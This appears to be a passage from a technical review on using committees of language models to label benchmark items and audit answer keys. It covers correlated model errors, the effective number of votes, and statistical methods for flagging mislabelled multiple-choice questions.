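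The items must also be independent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that judge whether AI agents completed their tasks. Attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together, so they provided less information than the same number of unrelated attempts. Under a standard test, 98% of attempts in one dataset qualified for automatic decisions, with a nominal 5% chance of exceeding the error limit. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the error exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time.

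Gan and colleagues treat each task as a unit when calculating the bound. Benchmark makers can do the same by treating all the questions from one textbook or template as a unit. Pan and Liew made 100 questions from each of ten textbooks, and a confusing chapter could have spoiled several of them. Questions from one book are probably less closely related than repeated attempts at one task, but ten books are very few for this correction. Gan and colleagues tested it in simulations with at least 20 tasks, and on a real dataset with 13 tasks they could not certify anything.

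The method also works best when higher confidence reliably means less disagreement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens as a model chooses among more responses. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement. For one model judging summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs when it chose among five responses and 34% when it chose among 20. They address this by narrowing the responses to a shortlist before choosing. Most multiple-choice items have four or five options, so the problem should be modest for them.

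The guarantee covers agreement with the experts who label the calibration set, not whether the answers are correct. If those experts share a misconception with the models, the method will count the resulting mistakes as successes.

### Replacing an existing label on two votes

Whether two votes should replace an existing label, as they did in Pan and Liew's majority tier, depends on where that label came from and how the third member voted.

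Suppose again that everyone errs independently, and that the model that wrote the label is also right 85% of the time. If the third member chose the existing label, that label and the answer with two votes are equally likely to be right, so replacing the label gains nothing. If the third member chose some other option, the answer with two votes is right about 89% of the time. If an expert who is right 95% of the time wrote the label, and the third member agrees with it, the answer with two votes is right only about 23% of the time. Real models' errors are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a benchmark maker who counts only the committee's votes ignores the evidence that the existing label provides.

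A split vote may also mean that the question is faulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that majority voting increases agreement between models and people, but warns that a majority can override a defensible minority interpretation. If two options are defensible, changing the label doesn't fix the question. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of specialist knowledge, three model judges vote only on whether to admit a question and do not choose a new answer. Two votes can admit a question, and one that fails is either returned to its human author for revision or dropped.

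Two votes are much safer to accept when they support an existing label. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that fit a character's personality, three experts answered 176 items without seeing the key. All three chose the existing label on 157 items, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept every label. This expert compared the labelled answer with the alternatives, which may have made the label easier to accept, and the voters were people, not models. Still, the result suggests that one dissenting vote is weak evidence against a label that the other two support.

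Two votes out of three should therefore never overwrite a label written by an expert. They are also too weak to decide the answer when a model wrote the label and the third member supports it. If no member supports the model's label, the two-vote answer is a reasonable provisional label for training data. In a benchmark, an expert should review the item before the label changes.

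## Why models that agree can be wrong together

When all the models on a committee choose the same wrong option, that option usually becomes the label without human review. If three fairly accurate models made mistakes independently, they would all choose the same wrong option on fewer than one item in a thousand, but real models make many of the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each member independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 68% of the time, the majority is right about 76% of the time with three members, 87% with nine and 97% with 25.

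The theorem fails when members' errors aren't independent. If 25 members always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 68% of the time, the same as a single member. Real committees fall somewhere between fully independent and identical errors, so a benchmark maker needs to know how much the members' errors overlap.

### The effective number of votes

To measure the overlap between two models, record a 1 for each item a model gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right. The correlation between the two models' errors is then

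φ = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same items. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.39, they are both wrong on about 17%. When one of them is wrong, the other is also wrong 57% of the time.

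The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as the committee. For k members whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ̄, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄).

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. Averaging k independent measurements divides their variance by k, but if the measurements are correlated, the variance is divided by a smaller number, which is the effective number of votes.

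Three members with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) = 3 / 1.78, or about 1.7 independent votes. Nine members are equivalent to about 2.2, and no committee with this correlation can exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

The number of effective votes describes how much the models' errors overlap, not how many errors they make. A committee of excellent models can have two effective votes and still produce very few wrong labels. The correlation also counts two models as failing together when they choose different wrong options on the same item.

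### Nine models worth about two votes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two observations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

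| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the committee's vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy of the vote with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The vote was no better than the best single model on MNLI and clearly worse on the other two datasets. As in Chen's study, though, a benchmark maker would not know in advance which model was best. The vote also scored about 8 to 22 percentage points lower than predicted for models whose errors are independent.

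On MNLI, the main dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent voters with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, since the committee's answer was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one model disagreed.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the answers more random barely changed the effective number of votes on MNLI, but asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. So reasoning may make individual models more accurate on some tasks without making their errors more independent.

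Using models from different families lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest, 0.16, was between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Pan and Liew's committee consisted of Llama 4 Scout and earlier or smaller Claude and Gemini models. If the same pattern holds for trading questions, Llama 4 Scout contributed most of the committee's independence.

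Kohli recommends treating results with caution if a committee's effective number of votes is less than half its number of members. This rule is too easy for a small committee to pass. A committee of three passes whenever its members' average correlation is below 0.5, while a committee of nine needs an average below 0.125. A benchmark maker will learn more from the correlation itself. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 to 300 items, so a calibration set large enough to choose a threshold can also be used to estimate the correlation reasonably well.

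### Why cleverer vote counting did not help

A majority vote counts every member equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each member is without any known correct answers. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's answers. It then estimates how often each member gives each answer when a particular label is correct, and uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of every label. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. A member that often confuses two labels has less influence on the choice between them.

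This works well when the members err independently, because agreement is then good evidence of accuracy. But if several models share a mistake, the method rates them as reliable because they agree. A member that correctly disagrees with them looks unreliable and loses influence.

In Kohli's tests, the Dawid-Skene method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI, made almost no difference on SNLI and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI. Weighting each vote by the model's measured accuracy gained at most 0.2 points, even though it used the human labels to set the weights. Weights based on the correlations gained 0.7 points on SNLI but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Liu also found no benefit from accuracy weights when a committee chose among proposed solutions to mathematics and science problems.

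The full Dawid-Skene method would suit multiple-choice items poorly in any case, because it estimates each member's error rates separately for each label. "Contradiction" means the same thing on every language-inference item, but option B on one item usually has nothing in common with option B on the next. A simpler version that estimates a single accuracy for each member avoids this problem, but it still treats shared errors as evidence of reliability.

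### Are these shared errors really errors?

People disagree about many language-inference items, so a model's answer may be reasonable even if it differs from the most common human label. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same answer as the models.

Disagreement among people also lowers the effective number of votes. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and applied the same formula. The draws were independent, but some items divide people more than others, so the ten labels counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That is still about twice as many as the nine models had.

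Kohli then looked only at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed. The models had 2.67 effective votes on these items, so their errors overlapped even where the answer was fairly clear. But the models shared far fewer errors where people mostly agreed. In the third of the sample where people disagreed least, all nine models were wrong on 5 of 334 items (1.5%), and not necessarily with the same answer.

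The 9.1% error rate is therefore probably an overestimate for a benchmark whose questions have clear answers. It may be more accurate for questions about what a trader should do in a particular market, where experts could also disagree. Even if the models' answers to contested questions are defensible, their agreement hides the lack of a clear answer, which a benchmark maker would want to know about.

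### Larger committees and newer models

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the same three kinds of items, the 32 models had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. Using newer models and a committee more than three times as large did not raise the number of effective votes.

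The researchers also compared the models' answers with the full spread of human labels, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. By one measure, the 32 models reproduced the human spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. By another, based on how varied their errors were, they resembled 4.2 to 6.5 people. These measures are useful for studying differences of opinion, but the count of about two votes is the most relevant for an answer key with one correct option per item.

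Choosing the members carefully did help. Li and colleagues compared every possible committee of five and of seven models with a committee of the most accurate individual models, on the three datasets and on a fourth about toxic comments. Replacing one or two of the most accurate models could make the committee's errors 25 to 56% more varied, by the second measure, while raising its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

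A somewhat weaker model that fails on different items can therefore be more useful than another strong one that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the committee. The gains may be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose and tested the committees on the same items. A benchmark maker would also need expert labels to know which replacement to make.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low number of effective votes does not always mean many wrong labels. Amazon researchers checked 12,726 product descriptions with 21 voters, made up of seven models with three prompts each. Each voter decided whether the text supported a claim about the product, contradicted it or did not settle it. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 voters had about 2.6 effective votes. Errors were more correlated between prompts given to the same model (0.53) than between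 different models (0.34). Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

All 21 voters together reached about 95% accuracy, and the best single voter reached 92.1%. Part of this lead may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. They counted the committee's answer as correct, without human review, whenever it matched the label assigned when the description was generated. But two experts also checked 100 unanimous answers from this group, the second without seeing the votes, and neither overturned any. This result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

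Scarinci and colleagues found far fewer unanimous mistakes than Kohli did, although their committee had only slightly more effective votes. The task probably explains most of the difference. In the Scarinci study, the answer was usually in the product text, and the original label also supported the audited answers. A benchmark maker therefore has to measure the error rate of unanimous answers directly.

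### Models that choose the same wrong option

When two models get the same item wrong but give different answers, the committee has a chance to notice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong option, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

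More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, the researchers' statistical model implies that two language models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Being from the same company raised that figure by only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more.

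Some of the matching "errors" may be correct answers to mislabeled questions, and strong models would be especially likely to share those answers. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even people would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random. But Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which is hard to explain in either of these ways. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related. Models sold under different names may be close relatives, and a benchmark maker can check for this by comparing their wrong answers.

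Forecasting questions produce even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether an event would happen. At that level, three models have about 1.2 effective votes. Much of this correlation would also appear among good human forecasters, since a surprising event makes everybody's forecast wrong in the same direction. The paper suggests three causes that would also affect other tasks: overlapping training data, similar use of human feedback in training, and similar model architectures.

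### How often unanimous answers are wrong

Liu's committee consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each from a different developer. All four gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions. Liu also reports that this happened on none of 530 mathematics problems, but the paper's main results imply about 2 cases among the 500 problems in MATH-500 alone. The four models agreed on a wrong answer to 4% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics benchmark.

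The four models agreed unanimously on only about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, and six of those answers were marked wrong. That is 3% of all the questions but about 23% of the unanimous answers. The 23% matters to a benchmark maker because it is the share of wrong labels in the unanimous tier. However, it comes from very few questions, and two of the six answers were correct but in a format that the grading program did not recognise. If those two are not counted as errors, the rate is about 15%. The models' overall accuracy on GPQA was also only 37%, and Liu's examples look like free answers, so a multiple-choice committee would probably do better.

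*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports higher error rates on medical exam questions. All eight votes came from the same model, Qwen3-8B, which is small by current standards. The error rates therefore measure how consistently one fairly weak model repeats its mistakes, and a committee of strong, different models should be wrong less often. On the standard exam set MedQA, a second small model, trained for medical reasoning, was wrong in 6.2% of its unanimous answers, compared with 13.4% for Qwen3-8B.

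| Voters | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models with three prompts each (Scarinci and colleagues) | Product descriptions | 0 of 100 audited |
| Four models (Liu) | MATH-500 | 0.5% |
| Four models (Liu) | OlympiadBench | 7.5% |
| Four models (Liu) | GPQA | 23%, or 15% after correcting the grading |
| Nine models (Kohli) | MNLI | 9.1% |
| Eight answers from Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | MedQA | 13.4% |
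| Eight answers from Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Medical questions in MMLU-Pro | 17.7% |
| Eight answers from Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | MedMCQA | 22.3% |
| Eight answers from Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | MedXpertQA, the hardest set | 79.0% |

Unanimous answers are sometimes, but not always, less reliable on harder questions. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, Liu's committee was right on only 43% overall, but it was right on all 6 problems where it was unanimous. In the medical study, the error rate rose with question difficulty. On MedXpertQA, Qwen3-8B was barely better than guessing overall, yet it gave the same answer eight times on 29% of the questions. A committee may still agree when questions are too hard for it, so a benchmark maker can't rely on the number of disputed items to tell whether they are too hard.

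### Shared conventions and attractive wrong options

Liu examined the four GPQA questions on which the models' shared answer actually differed from the label. On one, all four models gave a chemical energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the label gave the same quantity per gram. On another, they attributed a spectral line to its most familiar source in astronomy, but the label named a different one. On a question about a particle accelerator, they made the same assumption about how to count revolutions and arrived at 2,500 instead of 3,536. On the last, they named the right molecule but did not specify its three-dimensional structure.

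In each of the four cases, the models appear to have given the same wrong answer because they applied the same convention or shortcut. A committee can't detect such errors, because its members all agree. This includes the error on the energy question, though it is arguably a misunderstanding about units rather than a scientific mistake.

Kohli's models shared a simpler bias towards the "contradiction" label. On 26 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine got wrong, the main error was to label the item a contradiction when people had not, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the sample.

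A shared difficulty is most damaging when one wrong option attracts most of the models that don't know the answer. Liu's mathematical model separates these two effects. It lets the difficulty of the items vary, so that errors have the correlation φ̄, and then asks how often the members who are wrong choose the same option. If their average accuracy is a, all k members are wrong with probability

∏ [(1 − a)c + j] / (c + j), for j = 0 to k − 1, where c = 1/φ̄ − 1.

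Three committee members with 85% accuracy and a correlation of 0.39 between their errors are all wrong on 4.5% of items (0.15 × 0.48 × 0.63). The first member is wrong 15% of the time. When it is wrong, the second is also wrong 48% of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is also wrong 63% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.3% of items.

When two committee members are both wrong, the probability that they chose the same answer depends on how attractive each wrong option is. If three-quarters of the wrong answers go to one option and the rest are split equally between the other two, the members match about 60% of the time, as models did on HELM.

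| Errors of three members, each 85% accurate | All three wrong | All three choose the same wrong option | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, spread evenly over the wrong options | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Correlation of 0.39, spread evenly | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Correlation of 0.39, three-quarters on one option | 4.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The correlation and the attractive option together make a wrong unanimous label about 40 times as likely. Among 1,139 unanimous labels, the number in Pan and Liew's dataset, about 30 would be wrong instead of fewer than one. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for trading questions. They also suggest that an expert should check any question where the committee unanimously chooses an option that the question's writer designed to catch a common misconception.

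### Testing an agreed answer with counter-evidence

A benchmark maker can challenge a unanimous answer before accepting it. Wang and colleagues had the model write search queries that might support the other options or contradict its answer. A search program then retrieved medical documents, and the model answered the question eight more times with those documents provided. The prompt allowed but did not require it to change its answer. The researchers counted an answer as overturned if most of the eight new answers differed from it.

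On three sets of exam questions, the test overturned 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers from Qwen3-8B and 3.3 to 5.5% of the correct ones. The documents caused nearly all of these changes. On MedQA, the instruction to reconsider, given without documents, overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents overturned only 1.0% of the wrong ones. With a neutral instruction, the relevant documents still overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the correct ones.

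The test helps choose which labels experts should check, but it misses most of the wrong ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unanimous labels are wrong. At the rates above, the test would flag roughly 44 to 76 labels, of which about 14 to 27 would be wrong. An expert who checked the same number of labels at random would expect to find about 4 to 8 wrong ones. Either way, at least 73 wrong labels would remain in the answer key.

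The results also depend on how readily the model changes its answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed up to 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3% of its correct ones. Wang and colleagues did not test larger models or committees of different models. A stronger model may be better at recognising good counter-evidence, or it may be better at producing plausible reasons to reject it.

The explanations behind the votes gave a weaker signal. The researchers used a language program to check whether the eight explanations supported one another. Given one correct and one wrong unanimous answer from MedQA, this measure ranked the correct one higher about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Combining it with the counter-evidence test raised the figure to about 69%. With a threshold chosen on other labelled questions, the combined score accepted 55% of the unanimous answers. Of those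 accepted, 9.0% were wrong, down from the original 13.4% but still too high for most answer keys.

### Committees compared with trained checkers

Despite these shared errors, agreement between different models can be a better guide than the alternatives. Liu compared it with four models trained specifically to score solutions. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and each method had to choose one. The committee chose the solution whose final answer had the most support from models that had solved the problem separately.

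| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among the 12 solutions | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Trained checkers, worst to best | 92.8–95.6% | 33.3–56.7% | 26.8–32.3% |
| Committee of different models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |

The committee did at least as well as every trained checker on all three sets. Its lead over the best one could be due to chance on MATH-500 and GPQA. AIME 2024, from the same competition a year earlier, also has only 30 problems. The committee needed no special training, but three of the four checkers specialised in mathematics, so they were at a disadvantage on GPQA's science questions.

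Liu attributes the advantage to errors that overlap less. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. At these correlations, four voters are equivalent to about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent votes, respectively. Even this fraction of a vote gained over repeating one model seems valuable.

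Liu's result is compatible with Kohli's finding that a committee rarely beats its best member, because Liu compared the committee with checkers. Liu also notes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength.

Choosing the best available solution is also easier than producing an answer key. On GPQA, the committee chose better than the other methods, but nearly two-thirds of its choices were wrong, and for 47% of the questions none of the 12 solutions was correct.

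## When the committee contradicts a published answer key

Auditors also use committees to look for errors in published answer keys. They flag the items where enough models disagree with the key, then have someone check each one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models handle statistics exams, shows the procedure on a small scale. It used 73 multiple-choice questions from three exams. The researchers flagged every question on which at most one model had matched the key, then checked those keys against the original exam materials. Two keys were wrong, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The keys to the other flagged questions were correct. Some of those questions were hard, some needed an image, and some referred to another question that the models had not seen.

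Flag precision is the share of flagged items whose key turns out to be wrong when checked. If an auditor flags 50 items and 30 have wrong keys, the flag precision is 60%. The higher the precision, the less time experts spend checking keys that were right.

### Two audits with very different results

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, whose economics example appeared earlier, ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. They treated a question as disputed only if all 12 models chose the same option and it differed from the key. EconoTimes reports that 69 questions were disputed. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that differed from both the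 key and the models' answer.

Experts had already found 34 of these errors for MMLU-Redux, the re-annotated set of MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues published in 2024. Yue and Vance judged the other 35 items themselves. They found 29 wrong keys and left six items undecided. The first 34 are stronger evidence because the MMLU-Redux experts worked independently of this committee. Yue and Vance knew that 12 models had rejected the keys they were judging, which may have made them more likely to do the same. EconoTimes does not say how they selected the 5,406 questions from MMLU's 15,908.

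*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by having ten models answer 48,662 questions from them. The researchers flagged 1,140 questions and passed 998 of them to an automated verifier that searched for evidence. The verifier confirmed 238 wrong labels and rejected 653 flags as false alarms.

| | MMLU | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement needed to flag an item | All 12 models | At least half of 10 models |
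| Flagged items checked | 69 | 998 |
| Key wrong | 63 | 238 |
| Key right | 0 | 653 |
| Neither | 6 | 107 |
| Who checked | MMLU-Redux experts, Yue and Vance | Automated verifier |
| Flag precision | 91% | 24% |

The gap is too large for the small sample of 69 to explain. Even if all six unresolved keys are right, the 95% confidence interval for precision on MMLU is about 82% to 96%.

The two audits differ more in their false alarms than in the errors they found. For every 1,000 questions, the MMLU committee found about 12 wrong keys and raised at most one false alarm, while the cybersecurity committee found about five and raised about 13.

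### Possible reasons for the gap

Flag precision depends on three quantities. Let ε be the share of all items with a wrong key, s the share of those items that the committee flags, and f the share of correctly labelled items that it flags by mistake. Then

flag precision = εs / (εs + (1 − ε)f).

Most keys in a published benchmark are right, so even a small f, the fraction of correct keys that the committee flags, produces many false alarms. Suppose 3% of keys are wrong and the committee flags 40% of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the correct keys, its precision is 93%. If it instead flags 3% of the correct keys, it finds the same errors but its precision falls to 29%.

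The two audits differ in their thresholds, models, subjects and methods of checking, and any of these could have changed the result.

Mistakes in checking are unlikely to explain the whole gap in precision. For the cybersecurity audit to reach 91%, all 107 undecided items would have to have wrong labels, and the verifier would also have to have wrongly rejected 566 of the 653 flags it counted as false alarms. For MMLU, the 34 errors that the MMLU-Redux experts found independently are enough to give a precision of 49%, twice the cybersecurity figure. Mistakes in checking could close the gap only if Yue and Vance misjudged nearly all of their 29 items and the verifier also misjudged many of its own.

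The effect of model strength is easier to isolate. Land and Bikel ranked a single set of items twice by how many models disagreed with the label, first counting all their models and then only the ten strongest. In the first ranking, 73.5% of the top 200 items were mislabelled, compared with 91.5% in the second. Items in both rankings were checked the same way, so the difference comes from the choice of models.

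Yue and Vance used only models from three leading developers. The cybersecurity committee included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also four specialised cybersecurity models, three of them with only 8 billion parameters. Some of its members had trouble with the answer format. One of the eight benchmarks has 927 questions with several correct options, and the eight models that gave readable answers to it named just one option on 10 to 33% of those questions. If several models name the same single option, they may appear to agree that the key is wrong when it is correct.

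A single very strong model may be enough to produce useful flags without a committee. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had human experts examine answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the audited cases. A strong model makes few mistakes, so a larger share of its disagreements with the key come from errors in the key. These problems were not multiple-choice, and the faults included missing assumptions as well as wrong reference answers.

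The threshold probably matters too, but the evidence is less direct. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions. On 94 questions, no model chose the key's answer and at least eight agreed on another option. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys to these questions without seeing the models' answers, choosing its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every objection. The objection stood on 59 of the 94 questions (63%).

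This result and the threshold of eight votes out of 12 both fall between those of the other two audits. But this audit also differed in subject and checkers, and the 59 include questions that were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. The reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer on only 45 of the 94.

The same audit shows that disagreement among the models is a poor sign of a wrong key. It covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other. Objections to the key held up on 60 of them, but only four keys were wrong and two were outdated. The other 54 questions were ambiguous or had another defensible answer. For new items, a split vote is a good reason to call an expert. An auditor looking for wrong keys does better to start with questions where the models agree with each other and contradict the key.

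Subject is the hardest factor to assess. Cybersecurity questions draw on official records of vulnerabilities and attack techniques that change over time, so either a model or a key can be out of date. No study has used the same models, threshold and checkers on both cybersecurity and MMLU. Model strength is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the looser threshold probably widened the gap. The cybersecurity researchers could learn more by reporting precision for each number of votes against the key, from five to ten, and by having people recheck a sample of the verifier's decisions.

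### An image benchmark with 134 candidates

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* tested a strict threshold with three weaker models, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano, all small by current standards. They produced the 134 unanimous conflicts mentioned earlier, or 8.9% of MMStar's questions. Looser rules, which also counted partial agreement and cases where every model rejected the key, raised the share to 23.9%.

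Nobody has checked whether the 134 keys are wrong, and there is reason to expect many false alarms. When two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Small models that misread an image in the same way would produce this pattern even if the keys were right.

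The conflicts were most common in questions about what an image shows, at 11.6% of items on coarse perception and 14.4% of those on fine detail, compared with 4.4 to 6.8% in mathematics and reasoning. MMStar's makers may have labelled the perception questions less carefully, or these models may make more of the same mistakes on them. The researchers note that a separate re-annotation of MMStar found an error rate of the same order. This only weakly supports the flags, since two methods can find similar numbers of errors on different items.

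An earlier version of the audit program reported only 12 unanimous conflicts instead of 134 because a bug copied the key's option into some of the models' answers, which made the models appear to agree with the key. A low number of flags can look like evidence of a clean benchmark, so the auditor should test the program first, for example by changing a few keys on purpose and confirming that the program flags those items.

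This kind of voting also works poorly on yes/no questions. These questions have only one wrong answer, so models that are wrong always agree with each other, and unanimity is much weaker evidence of whether the key is correct.

### Flagging items from the pattern of right and wrong answers

If most models reject the published answer, a vote count can't distinguish a hard item from a mislabelled one. But the strongest models should choose that answer more often than the weak ones do if the item is hard and correctly labelled, and less often if it is mislabelled.

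*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses this idea. The Stanford researchers start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, the probability that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = σ(θ − z),

where z is the item's difficulty and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability rises with ability on every item. Models that do well overall should therefore do better on each item too, so an item's results should correlate positively with the models' total scores. A negative correlation suggests a fault. Two further measures compare the results on each item with those on all the other items.

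Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) proved invalid. However, in their summary for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers count ambiguous questions and grading faults as invalid, as well as wrong keys. A grading fault occurs when, for example, the software expects "4" and rejects "$4.00".

Among the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the experts judged about 30 invalid. In about 28 of these, the software had graded answers wrongly. Of the others, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. OpenAI's o1 model, used as a first reviewer, identified the invalid questions with 98% precision. Neither the share of invalid questions nor o1's precision is comparable with the 91% for MMLU, which counts only wrong keys.

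The researchers tested how many invalid questions their method finds, using 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which earlier reviewers had marked as invalid. Each of the three measures found many of the invalid questions near the top of its ranking and fewer further down, and each missed some that the others caught. The method can also flag a valid question that tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark, because models that are good at one skill may be poor at the other.

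Some faults in a benchmark would be hard to recognise without local knowledge. A Thai-speaking expert who reviewed a benchmark made from Thai exams found reasoning questions whose answers depended on cultural norms. In other questions, the software that read the scanned pages had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which changed the correct answer.

### The item-response method

Land and Bikel use a more detailed model from item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing human tests. For each item, it gives the probability that a model with ability θ chooses the labelled option:

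P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

The difficulty b sets the ability at which the curve changes, and a sets how sharply it changes. The probability of matching the label at very low ability, for instance by guessing, is c, and d is the same probability at very high ability. If the key is right, d should be close to 1, because a sufficiently able model would nearly always choose the labelled option.

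The method first estimates each model's ability, using only items on which generally better models also do better. This keeps badly labelled items from distorting the ability scores. It then fits two curves to every item with those abilities held fixed. One curve assumes d = 1, so that the probability of matching the label rises with ability. The other assumes d = 0, so that it falls. The item's score is the difference between how well the two curves fit:

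Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, meaning the average logarithm of the probability that a curve assigns to what each model did. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better, which makes the label suspect.

Suppose ten weak and ten strong models answer an item, and six of the weak models but only one of the strong ones choose the labelled option. The best-fitting curve that cannot fall as ability rises gives every model a 35% chance of choosing that option, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65. A falling curve can give the weak models a 60% chance and the strong ones a 10% chance, which raises the average to −0.50. The score is the difference, about 0.15, which is similar to the 0.125 and 0.158 of two faulty items that Land and Bikel use as examples.

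They applied the method to the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, after leaving out models whose results were too similar to those of others. Its lead over simpler rankings was clear but not huge:

| Items ranked by | Mislabelled among the first 100 | Mislabelled among the first 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Item-response score | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
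| Disagreement among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

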